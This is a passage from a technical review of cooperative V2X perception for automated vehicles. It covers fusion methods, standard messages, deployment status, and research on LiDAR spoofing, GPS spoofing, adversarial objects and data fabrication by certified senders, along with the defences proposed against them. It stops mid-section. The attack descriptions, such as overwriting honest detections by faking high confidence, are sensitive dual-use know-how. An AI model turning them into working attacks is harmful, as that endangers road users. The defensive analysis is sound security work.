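# Cooperative V2X perception as a safeguard against attacks and as an attack surface

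## What vehicles share and how a receiver uses it

Cooperative perception (also called "collaborative" or "collective" perception) is the sharing of sensor data among vehicles and roadside equipment, so that each can detect road users that its own sensors miss. The data travels over V2X, or vehicle-to-everything, radio. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) mostly need a clear line of sight, which objects on the street often block. Data from a second viewpoint helps a vehicle detect what is hidden. It also gives the vehicle something to compare its own sensor readings with when someone is attacking its sensors. But outside data can mislead a vehicle if the sender is dishonest or mistaken.

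Suppose an automated car approaches a junction from the south, in a town where traffic keeps to the right, and is about to turn right into a side street. A pedestrian crossing runs across the mouth of that street, and a van parked just before the corner hides half of it. A second car, waiting to leave the side street, can see the hidden half, and so can a roadside unit, which here is a pole on the far corner with a camera and a radio. The turning car is the receiving vehicle (papers call it the "ego" vehicle), and the waiting car and the roadside unit are the senders. If a child steps onto the hidden half of the crossing, the receiving vehicle's own sensors will detect her late, while both senders will see her from her first step. *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly the same scene, with a food truck and a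 running boy.

### Raw data, feature maps or object lists

A modern object detector works in two steps. An encoder turns the raw sensor data X into a feature map F, a grid of numbers that summarises what the sensor picked up in each patch of ground. A decoder then turns F into the output Y, a list of objects, each with a box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence. Senders can share data at any of these stages, and the three kinds of fusion differ only in where the merging happens. With E for the encoder, D for the decoder and N participants, the formulas of Huang and colleagues come down to this:

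$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{early fusion:}\quad & Y = D(E(\mathrm{fuse}(X_1,\dots,X_N)))\\
\text{intermediate fusion:}\quad & Y = D(\mathrm{fuse}(E(X_1),\dots,E(X_N)))\\
\text{late fusion:}\quad & Y = \mathrm{fuse}(D(E(X_1)),\dots,D(E(X_N)))
\end{aligned}
$$

Under early fusion, the waiting car sends its LiDAR points, and the receiving vehicle runs one detector over all the points together. A few laser returns from the child's shoulder in one scan and a few from her legs in another can add up to a detection that neither scan would support alone. Under late fusion, each sender runs its own detector and sends only a list of detected objects, so the evidence from those few returns is lost if it falls below the sender's threshold.

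Early fusion needs a lot of bandwidth. 5GAA (2023), an association that promotes cellular V2X, allows 35 Mbit/s for a LiDAR stream, 8 Mbit/s for video, and 300 to 1,400 bytes for a message listing detected objects. Sending ten of the largest object messages per second takes 112 kbit/s, about 1/300 of the LiDAR rate. The basic European V2X channel, which all stations within range share, has a default rate of 6 Mbit/s, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Vehicle C-ITS station profile* (2025), the rulebook that car makers and suppliers have agreed for equipped vehicles. One car's video would exceed that rate, while the object messages of about fifty cars would fit in theory, before any overhead.

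Intermediate fusion is supposed to need a data rate between those of raw LiDAR data and object lists. It does once the feature maps are compressed, but uncompressed maps may need more than either. For example, a grid of 200 by 200 cells with 64 numbers per cell, at two bytes per number and ten grids per second, takes about 410 Mbit/s, more than ten times the LiDAR stream. Researchers therefore put a lot of work into compressing feature maps, choosing which cells to send and choosing which neighbours to send them to. A feature map is also usable only by a decoder trained on maps of that kind, and two manufacturers' networks will not produce the same kind unless somebody arranges it. An object list entry such as "pedestrian, 1.2 metres per second, heading west" means the same in every car. A receiver can also check it for plausibility, which is hard to do with the 2.56 million numbers in the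 example grid.

Historically, most systems used late fusion. Intermediate fusion gained ground as deep learning improved, but mainly in research. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications on cooperative driving and found that evaluation was still concentrated in simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests. Published attacks on feature maps target intermediate fusion, which cars on the road mostly don't use.

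### Lining up position and time

Before it merges anything, the receiving vehicle has to work out where a sender's objects are relative to itself, and where they are *now*. For an object list the calculation is short:

$$
p = R(-\theta)\,(s + o + v\,\Delta t - r)
$$

Here s is the sender's position on the map, o is the object's offset from the sender, v is the object's velocity over ground and Δt is the age of the measurement. Adding s, o and vΔt gives the object's present position on the map. The receiving vehicle then subtracts its own position r and rotates the result by its own heading θ, which puts the object in the same frame as its own detections. Next, it matches the received objects to its own detections, for example by checking whether both describe the same cyclist, and combines each matched pair, usually giving more weight to the more certain measurement.

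Each term adds error. Under the consortium's profile, a station's clock is valid if it is within 20 ms of the common time, so two valid clocks can differ by almost 40 ms, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers about half a metre. A one-degree error in the waiting car's estimate of its own heading misplaces an object 40 metres away from it by 0.7 metres. The sender's position, s, enters the sum for every object in the message, so an error in the sender's GPS position shifts all the objects by the same amount. The receiving vehicle's own position also enters every sum, so an error in it has the same effect.

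The receiver shifts and rotates feature maps in the same way, cell by cell. Correcting them for time is harder because a feature grid has no separate velocity for each object, so a network has to learn the correction.

### The standard messages

Two standards define how to send object lists. In Europe, *Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines the Collective Perception Message (CPM). In North America, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), usually called J3224, defines the Sensor Data Sharing Message for vehicles and roadside units.

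A CPM starts with a reference time and a reference position. For a vehicle, that position is the point on the ground below the centre of its front edge. The message then lists the perceived objects, each with an identifier, a measurement time relative to the reference time, and a position; velocity, size and class are optional. Each value for an object's movement has an error margin that should hold 95% of the time. The sender can also attach a quality score from 0 to 15, which combines how long it has tracked the object, the detector's confidence and how consistently the object has been detected. Vehicles may generate CPMs every 100 to 1,000 ms, and some roadside units every 50 ms. The sender signs each message with a certificate, which shows that it has permission to send CPMs but doesn't show whether the content is true.

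The sender supplies all the error margins and quality scores. An honest sender uses them to warn the receiver that a detection is uncertain, but a dishonest sender can report a nonexistent child on the crossing with tight error margins and a quality score of 15.

### "No object reported" and "seen to be free"

If the roadside unit's latest message contains a cyclist and no pedestrian, the hidden half of the crossing may still be occupied.

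The roadside unit's message may omit the child because a bus is blocking the camera's view of the crossing, or because the unit has detected her but left her out of this particular message. Under ETSI's default rules, senders include a vehicle only when it is new to them, has moved more than 4 metres, has changed its speed or direction noticeably, or has been missing from their messages for a second. They include pedestrians about every half second and leave out objects with a quality score of 3 or less. When the radio channel is crowded, a sender that supports several channels may also drop objects that other stations have reported recently, and ETSI suggests a limit of ten omissions in a row. This saves bandwidth but reduces corroboration, since the waiting car may omit the child because the roadside unit has already reported her.

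To claim that an area is free, a sender has to describe what it can see. In the CPM, it gives the type and field of view of its sensors, normally once a second, and its confidence that it would correctly detect objects and empty space there. The receiving vehicle can then draw rays from the sensor past the edges of each reported object and mark everything behind the object as shadow. The rest of the field of view is free space, with the stated confidence. A sender can also mark exceptions, such as an area behind a car that its radar does reach. Because messages leave out some objects, the receiver has to remember objects from earlier messages and keep predicting their movement, or the shadows will be wrong.

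The result is an occupancy map that marks each patch of ground as free, occupied or unknown. In the junction scene, the hidden half of the crossing starts as unknown for the receiving vehicle. It becomes free if a roadside unit reports the area as visible and empty, but stays unknown if the unit only lists no pedestrian there. This difference also matters when sources disagree. If the waiting car reports a child where the roadside unit has declared free space, one of them must be wrong, but if the unit just did not list her, both can be right.

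### What is on the road in late 2026

Europe has the best documented deployment. Böhm's *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025) counts about 3,000 roadside units and 2.5 million equipped vehicles across 21 countries. C-ITS, short for cooperative intelligent transport systems, is the European term for these services. The EU alone has roughly 250 million passenger cars, so a car waiting in the side street has about a one in a hundred chance of being equipped. Most equipped cars are made by the Volkswagen group. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* (2025) reports more than two million equipped cars built for Europe, and *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), from the group's software company CARIAD, gives 2.3 million.

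These cars mainly exchange their own position and speed, plus hazard warnings. Varadi (2023), in a roadmap for the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, places warnings based on other cars' state sensors (a braking system that has detected ice, for instance) before warnings based on their perception sensors, with cooperative manoeuvres such as automated merging after that. The consortium had planned to make collective perception one of the first additions in release 2.0 of its rules, but the vehicle profile it issued in December 2025 has chapters on cooperative awareness and hazard notification and none on collective perception. The companion documents in the consortium's *Release Overview* (2025) cover triggers for warnings about hazards such as bad weather, stationary vehicles and wrong-way drivers. For roadside services, CINEA, the EU agency that funds much of the equipment, lists roadworks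 warnings, speed limits and advice on catching a green light. The European object-sharing message is a finished standard, but the common rules for production cars don't yet include it.

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* (2026) describes a 2025 demonstration in Atlanta with an automated research vehicle. A roadside camera detected a pedestrian hidden by an emergency vehicle, and a roadside unit broadcast the detection in the J3224 format. The research vehicle, approaching from behind, yielded without ever having the pedestrian in its line of sight. In simulation, the method cut pedestrian collisions by up to 98%. That figure is a best case for a few chosen scenarios, and the agency lists tests with delays, lost packets and sensor errors as future work.

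On wider American deployment, 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions a first "day one deployment district" at the same Atlanta congress. It also mentions a Shanghai event on cellular V2X, the radio family that China has adopted. In 2024 China named 20 cities for pilots that connect cars, roadside sensors and cloud servers, but pilots and events are weak evidence of how many ordinary cars there use shared object lists. Japan has had a related service since 2015, when Toyota began selling ITS Connect. It uses roadside sensors at some junctions to help warn drivers who are turning across traffic.

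It is unclear from public sources whether any production car brakes or steers in response to a list of detected objects sent by another station, and the European profile makes this unlikely to be common in Europe. Some production vehicles do slow down in response to some form of V2X data. Volkswagen offers a version of its Travel Assist that can reduce speed for the end of a traffic queue before the queue is visible. The company does not specify the message type, but a hazard warning would be enough. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Driving Trust, Interoperability and Progress of C-ITS for safety, ADAS & AD* treats the first cooperative driver-assistance functions as the next step after hazard warnings.

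### Two different attacks

Two easily confused kinds of attack are possible at the junction. In a *local sensor attack*, the attacker targets the receiving vehicle's own sensing, for example by firing laser pulses at its LiDAR so that a nonexistent car appears in the side street, transmitting false GPS signals, or putting up an object whose shape or pattern fools the detector. The waiting car and the roadside unit still send genuine data, which may expose the attack. In *data fabrication*, the receiving vehicle's sensors work correctly, but a sender transmits false data. The attacker controls the waiting car's V2X unit, which has a valid certificate, and uses it to report a child who isn't there or to report that the crossing is clear while a child is on it.

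A receiving vehicle should give outside data more weight during a local sensor attack and less during data fabrication. When its LiDAR and the waiting car disagree about the crossing, it cannot tell which attack is under way. An honest sender can also transmit false data if somebody is spoofing its sensors. ETSI observes that enough independent sources of intact data may allow a receiver to identify manipulated data. The message format does not define how many sources are enough or what makes them independent. 5GAA likewise left trust and functional safety to future work when it described how sensor sharing would be implemented.

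### How researchers score detection

Researchers score a detected box by its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. If the box for a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is off by 0.3 metres lengthwise, its IoU is still 0.88. The same error gives an IoU of only 0.33 for a pedestrian whose box is 0.6 metres square. Common thresholds for counting a detection as correct are 0.5 and 0.7, so an alignment error that hardly matters for cars can turn a correctly reported pedestrian into a miss.

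*Average precision* (AP) builds on that threshold. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system reports. As the system accepts less confident detections, recall rises and precision tends to fall. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it runs from 0 to 1, with higher values being better. It is a reasonable summary of a detector's performance but a poor measure of safety under attack. In a test set with 10,000 objects, an attack that erases the one child on the crossing lowers recall by only 0.01 percentage points.

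Systems that detect attacks need a different pair of metrics. The *true positive rate* is the share of attacks that the system flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest cases that it flags by mistake, and its practical meaning depends heavily on what counts as a case. If each message is a case and an honest sender transmits ten a second, a 1% rate produces 360 false alarms an hour from that sender.

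## Detecting an attack on a vehicle's own sensors with outside data

When an attacker fires laser pulses at the receiving vehicle's LiDAR to fake a car in a side street, the pulses hit only that sensor. A waiting car's LiDAR scanning the same patch of road detects only asphalt, because no car is there to reflect its pulses. The fake car's points therefore appear in the receiving vehicle's scan but not in the waiting car's.

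A vehicle can also check its LiDAR against its own cameras without outside data, but an attacker who fakes both can defeat this check. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated such an attack on 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, by adding a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR scan. The paired fakes fooled a modern camera-and-LiDAR detector 85.5% of the time. Khan edited recordings and built no attack hardware, so it remains unclear how hard it would be to make the two fakes agree on a real street. To fool a second vehicle as well, the attacker would need more equipment aimed at that vehicle, and the new fake would have to be consistent with the first.

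### Comparing two LiDAR scans

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, turned this idea into a full procedure, from raw scans to steering commands. Vehicle A may be under attack, and a neighbour B sends A its raw scan. The procedure covers three attacks:

- A *phantom* attack injects points that look like an obstacle.
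- A *removal* attack injects points between the LiDAR and a real pedestrian, so that the sensor registers the earlier returns and loses the pedestrian's.
- An *adversarial object* is a real object with a shape that the detector fails to recognise.

In all three cases, the procedure assumes, A's scan still contains points that a comparison can use.

**Occupied areas.** A removes the ground and everything on its stored map, such as walls, from its scan. Its detector draws boxes around the objects it recognises. For each box, A works out the ground the object covers and the ground it hides. It projects the object's points straight down, extends the laser ray through each point to the ground, and takes the convex hull of both sets (the smallest convex shape that contains them). If the LiDAR is 1.8 metres up and a child 1.2 metres tall stands 12 metres away, the ray that just clears her head reaches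 the ground at 36 metres, so her occupied area is a strip from 12 to 36 metres. A widens each area slightly to allow for sensor noise and gaps between neighbouring laser points. It then converts B's scan to its own coordinates and repeats the process.

**Scan match.** A now checks whether any of the ground footprint of its own points falls outside B's occupied area. It checks the boxed objects first, then deletes their points. It treats any remaining points, which belong to no box, as a sign of a removal attack or an adversarial object.

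| A's points | Position relative to B's occupied area | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a box | At least partly outside | Phantom |
| Inside a box | Entirely inside | Real obstacle |
| In no box | At least partly outside | Removal attack |
| In no box | Entirely inside | Adversarial object, or a removal attack whose injected points lie where B cannot see |

**Unsafe region.** Whatever the diagnosis, A marks as unsafe only the ground that both vehicles' occupied areas have in common:

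$$
C = \Big(\bigcup_k U_{A,k}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_m U_{B,m}\Big)
$$

where the U's are the occupied areas of the individual obstacles. If A and B face each other with the child between them, A's strip runs away from A and B's runs away from B, and they overlap roughly where she stands. A phantom in open view of B has no counterpart in B's scan and drops out. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any real obstacle on ground that both vehicles can scan stays inside C during any of the three attacks.

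**Controller.** The vehicle plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first, and plans again. Each plan has to satisfy

$$
h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)
$$

where h measures how far the vehicle is outside the unsafe region and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, a vehicle 5 metres from the region may get no closer than 4 metres in the next step and 3.2 in the one after. It can approach the region but never enter it.

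Zhang and colleagues tested this in four scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two cars 20 metres apart. With no attack and a pedestrian between the cars, both cars detected the pedestrian and the procedure reported no attack. With a phantom 8 metres ahead of car A, car B's scan was empty at that spot and the unsafe region disappeared. The other two scenes were removal attacks. B could partly see the injected points in one, and the pedestrian hid them from B in the other. In both, the procedure raised an alarm and kept the pedestrian in the unsafe region. In a separate run, the controller steered a car about 9.5 metres to its goal, around an unsafe region.

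So the logic works on the cases it was built for. The tests included no adversarial object and no removal attack in full view of B. They also had only one attack-free scene, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A high rate seems likely because the procedure treats every point that is neither on the map nor in a box as the trace of an attack, and a real street has many such points, from bins put out for collection, overhanging branches and bicycles chained to posts.

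### What the comparison takes for granted

The procedure assumes at most one attack at a time, on at most one LiDAR, unless the attack is an adversarial object. The reason given is that spoofing equipment covers a narrow angle, and that feeding two cars the same false data would take several well-coordinated spoofers.

A less obvious assumption is that injected points stay in A's scan. LiDARs have a minimum range, which *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists as 1 metre for the Velodyne VLP-16. If an attacker places false returns closer than that and the vehicle's software discards them as invalid, A's scan has no points where the pedestrian should be or in front of that spot. Neither A's occupied area nor its overlap with B's then includes the pedestrian, so the rule that removes phantoms would remove a real person whom B can see. A safer rule would treat areas with missing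 returns as unknown instead of free.

The intersection also removes from A's unsafe region anything on shared ground that is missing from B's scan, so a dishonest B could use it to remove the child. Whether A should trust its own scan or B's after a mismatch is a separate problem. The 2023 procedure resolves it by assuming that B is honest.

Zhang and colleagues leave attacks on localization out of scope, but the comparison depends on an accurate position for A. If A's position is off by a metre to the side, A's and B's detections of the same pedestrian no longer overlap, and A classifies a real person as a phantom. A vehicle would have to check its position before it compares objects.

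Finally, B has to send raw scans, and according to 5GAA, a single LiDAR stream needs nearly six times the default data rate of the basic European channel. Object lists with free-space information are enough for A to detect a phantom, because B can report that the spot is visible and empty. They can also reveal a pedestrian whom a removal attack has hidden from A. But they omit the LiDAR points outside the detected objects' bounding boxes, which are the only trace of an object that neither vehicle's detector recognises.

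### Help from the roadside, and how accurate it must be

A roadside unit at a junction is always there when it is needed, even if no neighbouring car is. In *WIP: Infrastructure-Aided Defense for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2022) sorted the published attacks on automated vehicles by what a roadside unit would have to do to counter them.

Attacks involving signs and signals are the easiest to detect with outside data. The survey lists eight attacks that hide traffic signs, four that create false ones and three that change the detected colour of a traffic light. The road authority knows what its signs and lights are showing, so it can broadcast this information with their coordinates. A stop sign doesn't move, so a vehicle can receive the message 200 metres before reaching it, and a delay of 100 ms hardly matters. But the vehicle still needs to know its own position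 to know where to stop.

*Moving objects* make up most of the list, with 20 attacks that hide objects, eight that create them, four that shift them and four that disable detection. Here the roadside unit has to detect the objects itself and keep sending fresh positions. Luo and colleagues estimated how accurate those positions must be from a narrow local lane, 2.7 metres wide, and a Lincoln MKZ, which they put at 2.12 metres:

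$$
2.70 - 2.12 = 0.58\ \text{m}
$$

The worst case is an obstacle that the roadside unit reports as just outside the lane when it is really inside. A car that keeps to the far edge of the lane leaves 0.58 metres free on the obstacle's side. If the obstacle extends further than that into the lane, the car hits it even on the best available path.

*Localization* attacks, such as GPS spoofing, are less numerous (the survey found five) and need more accuracy. The roadside unit sends the positions of all the cars that it detects, and the receiving vehicle works out which of them is itself. It then follows that track and compares it with its own position estimate. A car in the middle of the lane has half the spare width on each side:

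$$
\frac{2.70 - 2.12}{2} = 0.29\ \text{m}
$$

An error larger than this can put a car over the line without the check detecting it. The method also requires the vehicle's position to be genuine at first contact. If the spoofing began a street earlier, the vehicle may mistake another car for itself.

Luo and colleagues tested the idea on a stretch of more than 1,000 metres with roadside LiDAR along its whole length. The median localization error was 0.68 metres with the detector from Apollo 5.0, an open-source driving system, and 0.82 metres with PIXOR, a detector from Uber. Both medians exceed both limits. They also somewhat understate the error a vehicle under attack would face, because the test used the detected object closest to the car's true position in each frame, and such a vehicle can't make that choice. However, only sideways error counts towards the limits, and the published medians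 combine it with error along the road. The limits are also for a narrow lane. On a 3.6-metre lane, the usual width on American motorways, the localization limit would be 0.74 metres and the Apollo median would just pass, although half of all frames would still have a larger error than that median.

### Roadside accuracy and delay in 2025 and 2026

Both of those detectors were already a few years old in 2022. Newer systems have smaller errors, though mostly still too large for the narrow lane. *Ufil* (2026), a framework for locating vehicles from the roadside, had root-mean-square errors of 0.11 metres along the road and 0.31 metres across it in CARLA. If the sideways errors follow a bell curve around zero, about a third of them exceed 0.29 metres. The framework also uses the position messages that cars send about themselves. This is sensible for traffic monitoring, but it weakens a test for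 GPS spoofing, because a spoofed car's messages carry the false position.

On real roads, how closely roadside sensors match a vehicle's position depends heavily on the site. *A Multi-modal Detection System for Infrastructure-based Freight Signal Priority* (2026) compared roadside LiDAR tracks with GPS tracks after calibration. The average gap was 0.345 metres at an intersection and 0.885 metres between intersections, where the largest gap reached 3.36 metres. At the site between intersections, the calibration object stood farther from the LiDAR and returned fewer points. These figures come from three trajectories in total, and GPS has its own errors. In a work zone, *Lessons Learned from the Real-World Deployment of Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) found that roadside LiDAR tracked a test car to the correct lane. Lane-level accuracy is useful but much coarser than 0.29 metres.

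The type of sensor also matters. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) reports that, in 19 short recordings, a connected car's LiDAR detected the target vehicle far more reliably than the roadside radar did. Roadside radar may therefore be a poor check on a car's LiDAR when that LiDAR is good.

Roadside LiDAR has more trouble with pedestrians than with cars. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) reports generally strong detection of cars and trucks at a New York intersection, but less reliable positions for small objects. A likely reason is that small objects return few laser points. In *CoInfra*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) made recordings with LiDARs on light poles in Waterloo, Canada. A bus in these recordings may return over a thousand points, while a pedestrian often returns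 fewer than ten.

Delay looks like less of an obstacle. The 14 roadside nodes in *CoInfra* needed about 52 ms to process a frame, and commercial 5G then took 28 to 32 ms on average to carry the results to a cloud server. Rain and snow barely changed the average, and fewer than 0.5% of messages took more than 100 ms on the network. (Sending camera images instead took over two seconds and lost 64% of the messages.) The server then waits for slower nodes, which brings the total to roughly 105 ms if it waits two standard deviations beyond the average. The measurements stop at the server, but if the trip from there to the vehicle takes another 30 ms, the data arrives about 135 ms old.

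In that time a car at 50 km/h covers 1.9 metres, far more than either of the limits above. But the receiving vehicle can correct for steady movement, as it does with any object list, so only a change in speed leaves an error. For a car that starts braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, that error is about 7 centimetres. More elaborate processing takes longer. *PRISA* (2026), a roadside system that assesses collision risk at intersections, took 194 ms before any radio transmission, including 143 ms to predict trajectories and 21 ms to detect and track the objects. For a cross-check, the roadside unit should send the detections without waiting for the predictions.

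The attacks that are feasible today also leave some time to check the vehicle's sensors against outside data. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) judge that faking an object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR is still difficult and that a moving phantom at medium range is more practical. The victim's software predicts that the phantom will cross the car's path, and the car brakes hard. The phantom has to persist over many frames to cause this, and in that time a roadside unit that sends ten messages a second can contradict it several times.

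### Catching GPS spoofing with roadside data

*Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, by Wang, Hong and Ban, describes a defense against false GPS signals that needs no roadside LiDAR or camera. A roadside unit broadcasts its coordinates over an encrypted link, and the vehicle estimates its distance from the unit using properties of the radio signal. One distance only places the vehicle somewhere on a circle, but several distances in a row, combined with the vehicle's record of how it moved between them, narrow this down to a position.

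The usual position estimate combines GPS with motion sensors, which makes it vulnerable to a gradual attack. If the false signal drifts slowly, it drags the estimate along, and each new false reading looks plausible next to the last. Wang and colleagues therefore keep a second estimate that never uses GPS. It starts from the last roadside position and moves forward using the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Every GPS reading z is then compared with this protected estimate x:

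$$
r = \lVert z_{\text{GPS}} - x_{\text{roadside}} \rVert
$$

Alarms come from an *isolation forest*, a machine-learning method that splits data at random and flags readings that separate from the rest after few splits. Its inputs are r, the uncertainty of r, and a conventional measure of how far GPS departs from the usual estimate. After an alarm, the vehicle ignores GPS and resets its position to the protected estimate.

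The tests used 53 simulated trips in Seattle and recorded trips by 15 real vehicles. One attack shifted the GPS position by a constant 4 metres, and the other shifted it by a growing amount. The table compares the method with the best of three detectors that have no roadside data. F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1. The delay is counted in GPS readings, which arrived once per second.

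| Trips and attack | F1, with / without roadside data | Recall with roadside data | Delay with roadside data | Position error, with / without (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, constant | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.43 / 4.53 |
| Simulated, gradual | 0.78 / 0.48 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.42 / 4.58 |
| Real, constant | 0.93 / 0.66 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.17 / 1.90 |
| Real, gradual | 0.73 / 0.45 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.17 / 1.19 |

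The gain comes more from the roadside data than from the choice of algorithm, since a different learning method with the same inputs did nearly as well. Position error improves the most, because the vehicle has a trustworthy reference to fall back on after the alarm. Detecting a gradual attack on the real trips still took six readings, no faster than two of the detectors without roadside data, and by then the GPS signal was off by about 1.5 metres. The position errors are root-mean-square values over whole trips, so they can hide a short but dangerous deviation.

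About a quarter of the readings flagged in the simulated trips were genuine, so those alarms were false. But every simulated trip contained an attack. Attacks are rare in ordinary driving, so nearly all the alarms there would be false.

Detection of gradual attacks also depended on the spacing of roadside units. Each unit reached 500 metres in every direction, so units 1,000 metres apart covered the road continuously, and F1 was 0.83. At 2,000 metres apart, half of the road had no coverage, the inertial estimate drifted for longer, and F1 fell to 0.62.

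Even on the real trips, the roadside signals were simulated, and Wang and colleagues assumed that they were secure. A test by Jiménez and Arquero-Gallego (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, casts doubt on this assumption. They transmitted false satellite signals to commercial V2X units, one made for vehicles and one for the roadside. Both were susceptible, and neither detected the attack. A roadside unit that gets its position from satellites can thus broadcast false coordinates to the cars it is supposed to protect. Because the roadside unit doesn't move, the obvious remedy is to survey its position once and store it.

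Attackers can also corrupt a vehicle's position estimate without spoofing GPS. Many automated vehicles locate themselves by matching LiDAR scans to a map, and *SLAMSpoof* (2025) showed that injected laser points can disturb the match enough to send a vehicle off the road. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made the attack work in feature-rich surroundings such as city streets, where earlier versions often failed. It also introduced a defence that uses only the vehicle's inertial sensors, which detected the attack and reduced the drift. Inertial estimates get worse with time, so a position estimate from a roadside unit would be a useful second check, particularly on long trips, though the on-board check works even where there is no roadside unit.

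### Objects that fool several vehicles, and sensors that stay put

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, designed a physical attack using objects that one car misses and others detect, so that the honest car that misses them looks dishonest. They also measured how often the targeted car missed each object with and without shared detections. One object was a car with a reshaped rear. In simulated traffic, the PIXOR LiDAR detector missed it in 88.5% of frames when the targeted car worked alone and in 30.3% after late fusion with its neighbours' object lists. With PointPillars, another LiDAR detector, the rate fell from 90.8% to 24.4%.

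Sharing therefore undid most but not all of the attack, since the same systems missed an ordinary car in only 3% to 4% of frames after fusion. The case also favours sharing, because Liu and colleagues shaped the object to stay visible from other angles, which their plan required.

Other attacks try to hide an object from every vehicle nearby. Liu and colleagues note that some earlier adversarial objects are designed to evade detection from every viewpoint, and Zhang and colleagues accept that a single object may fool several LiDARs. If the receiving vehicle and the waiting car run similar detectors, both may leave the object out of their lists, and late fusion, which merges those lists, will miss it too. Comparing raw scans works better in principle, because a solid object still reflects laser light. Both scans then contain unexplained points in the same place, and the vehicle can avoid that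 place without knowing what is there. This case is the last row of the scan-match table, and the CARLA tests covered it only with a removal attack.

Roadside units are also vulnerable because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a sensor on a pole stays in one position, so an attacker can aim a laser at it once and leave the laser there. Adversarial objects are easier to design too, because the attacker knows the exact angle from which the sensor will view them.

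A moving car used to be much harder to target with a spoofer than a stationary sensor, but the difference is shrinking. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes equipment that automatically finds, tracks and aims at a moving car's LiDAR. It also describes a removal attack that can work on recent LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting, a feature meant to let the sensor recognise its own pulses. To hide the child from both the receiving vehicle and the roadside unit, an attacker would need two spoofers, only one of which would have to follow a moving target. If the waiting car can also see the crossing, the attacker would need a third.

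## Inserting and removing objects by sending false data

An attacker who controls the waiting car doesn't need any laser spoofers, because the car can send false data straight to the receiving vehicle.

### Why message security does not stop it

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, define the attacker as someone with physical control of at least one vehicle that takes part in cooperative perception, which can be the attacker's own car. The attacker controls the vehicle's software and hardware, and so can change LiDAR points, feature maps or object lists before the vehicle sends them. The attacker cannot break the encryption and does not control every nearby vehicle, so some senders remain honest.

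Encryption and signatures protect a message only in transit. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) points out that the V2X authentication standards do nothing about data that the sender falsified before transmission. An authority could revoke the sending car's certificate, but only after someone established that the car had sent false data.

Running the perception software in a protected part of the processor, a *trusted execution environment*, would make tampering harder. Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks. It also leaves the sensor's cable exposed, since the protected software would process and sign a fake scan sent through the cable.

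An outsider without a certificate can jam the radio. The receiving vehicle then loses the outside data, but its own detections remain correct. An attacker with a valid identity can make the combined result worse than what the vehicle would have detected alone.

### The attack as a formula

Zhang and colleagues write the attacked result for one LiDAR frame as follows (with the frame number left out):

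$$
y' = g\big(f(V),\; f(A)+\delta,\; f(X)\big)
$$

V is the receiving vehicle's own sensor data, A is the attacker's, and X is the data of all the honest senders. The function f is the processing before sharing, and g is everything the receiving vehicle does afterwards. The attacker's change to the shared data, δ, changes the result from the normal list of objects, y, to y′.

The function f is the identity under early fusion, the encoder E under intermediate fusion, and E followed by the decoder D under late fusion. The plus sign means ordinary addition only for feature maps. For points and object lists, δ means adding, moving or deleting entries.

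The attacker looks for the δ that brings y′ closest to the desired result, for example a list without the child. The values must be in a normal range, a LiDAR scan must look like a real one, and the calculation must finish in time. The attacker also controls only one of the inputs to g. How far that input can change the output depends on how g merges them all, so the three kinds of fusion fail in different ways.

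### Object lists

Under late fusion, the attacker adds a false entry to the waiting car's object list, reporting with high confidence a pedestrian on the hidden half of the crossing. The receiving vehicle can't see that spot, so it can't check the report against its own detections. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, insertion worked in 98.7% of 300 scenarios.

Removal worked in 0.3% of scenarios, or one in 300. The attacker left the target out of its own list, but the receiving vehicle merges all the lists it gets. If the roadside unit reports the child, she stays in the merged list even when the waiting car omits her. If no honest source can see her, she will be missing, as she would have been without cooperative perception.

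The 0.3% figure applies to an attacker who only omits the object. A receiver usually removes duplicates by keeping the most confident of several overlapping boxes. Zhang and Mao (2024), in *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, note that an attacker can overwrite the honest boxes by faking a high confidence, and they use this method to shift objects slightly. An attacker could also report the crossing as visible and empty, which contradicts the roadside unit's report. The outcome then depends on how the receiver resolves conflicts.

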